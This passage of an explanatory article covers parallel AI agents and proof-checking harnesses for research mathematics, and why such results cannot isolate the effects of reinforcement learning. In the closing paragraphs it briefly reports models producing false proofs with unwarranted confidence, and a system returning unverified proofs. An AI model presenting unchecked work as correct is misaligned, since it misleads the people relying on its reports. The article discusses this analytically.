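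Running many agents in parallel can make up for the narrowness of each one, up to a point. If each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking a useful route, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 agents will take it. If training has reduced each agent's chance to one in a million, the 63% falls to 1%. Large numbers of agents therefore help most when training has made the model's rare ideas less likely but has not almost eliminated them.

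Agents can also receive different instructions, share partial results or use different models. ProofCouncil's mix of models solved two more problems in First Proof's third round than GPT-6 Astra alone, but cost $1,888 compared with $36. The improvement could have come from more varied ideas, more checking or more computation. A harness doesn't guarantee an improvement, since MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra and solved three fewer problems than the model alone.

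*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a parallel search in more detail. NVIDIA's Nemotron model writes 128 attempts at a proof, and the same model checks each distinct one 64 times. The system accepts a proof only if at least 60 checks give usable verdicts and all of those are positive. If no proof passes, the system refines each of the 32 highest-ranked proofs four ways, for up to eight rounds in all. That allows up to 1,024 attempts and 65,536 checks.

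The system explores broadly in the first round, then concentrates on the proofs the checker ranks highest. It can drop a promising but incomplete approach if the checker underrates it. If no proof passes the model's checks after the last round, the system still returns the highest-ranked one.

### Why these results can't isolate reinforcement learning

None of these tests included a base model, and comparing GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of any changes in pretraining, fine-tuning or tools. If OpenAI used RLVR as other developers do, the successes show that it did not prevent the models from solving hard new problems, but not how many problems the same models could have solved without it, or which methods they lost. It is also unclear whether RLVR caused the false proofs, because imitation, human preferences and the prompt can all encourage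 a model to sound certain.

Developers also seldom publish their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who complains of this and says developers often don't disclose the number of attempts or the cost. OpenAI's figure of about 4,000 problems is a useful exception, but the company published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 results. For the rest, nobody outside the company can count the false proofs and abandoned approaches that came before a success.

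Lean makes the published successes more trustworthy but also removes false claims from the record. In the Erdős benchmark, 66 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts ended without a verified proof. That result doesn't show whether the model detected its failure or accepted a false argument that it couldn't formalise. A low rate of false claims among Lean-checked results therefore reflects the checker as well as the model.
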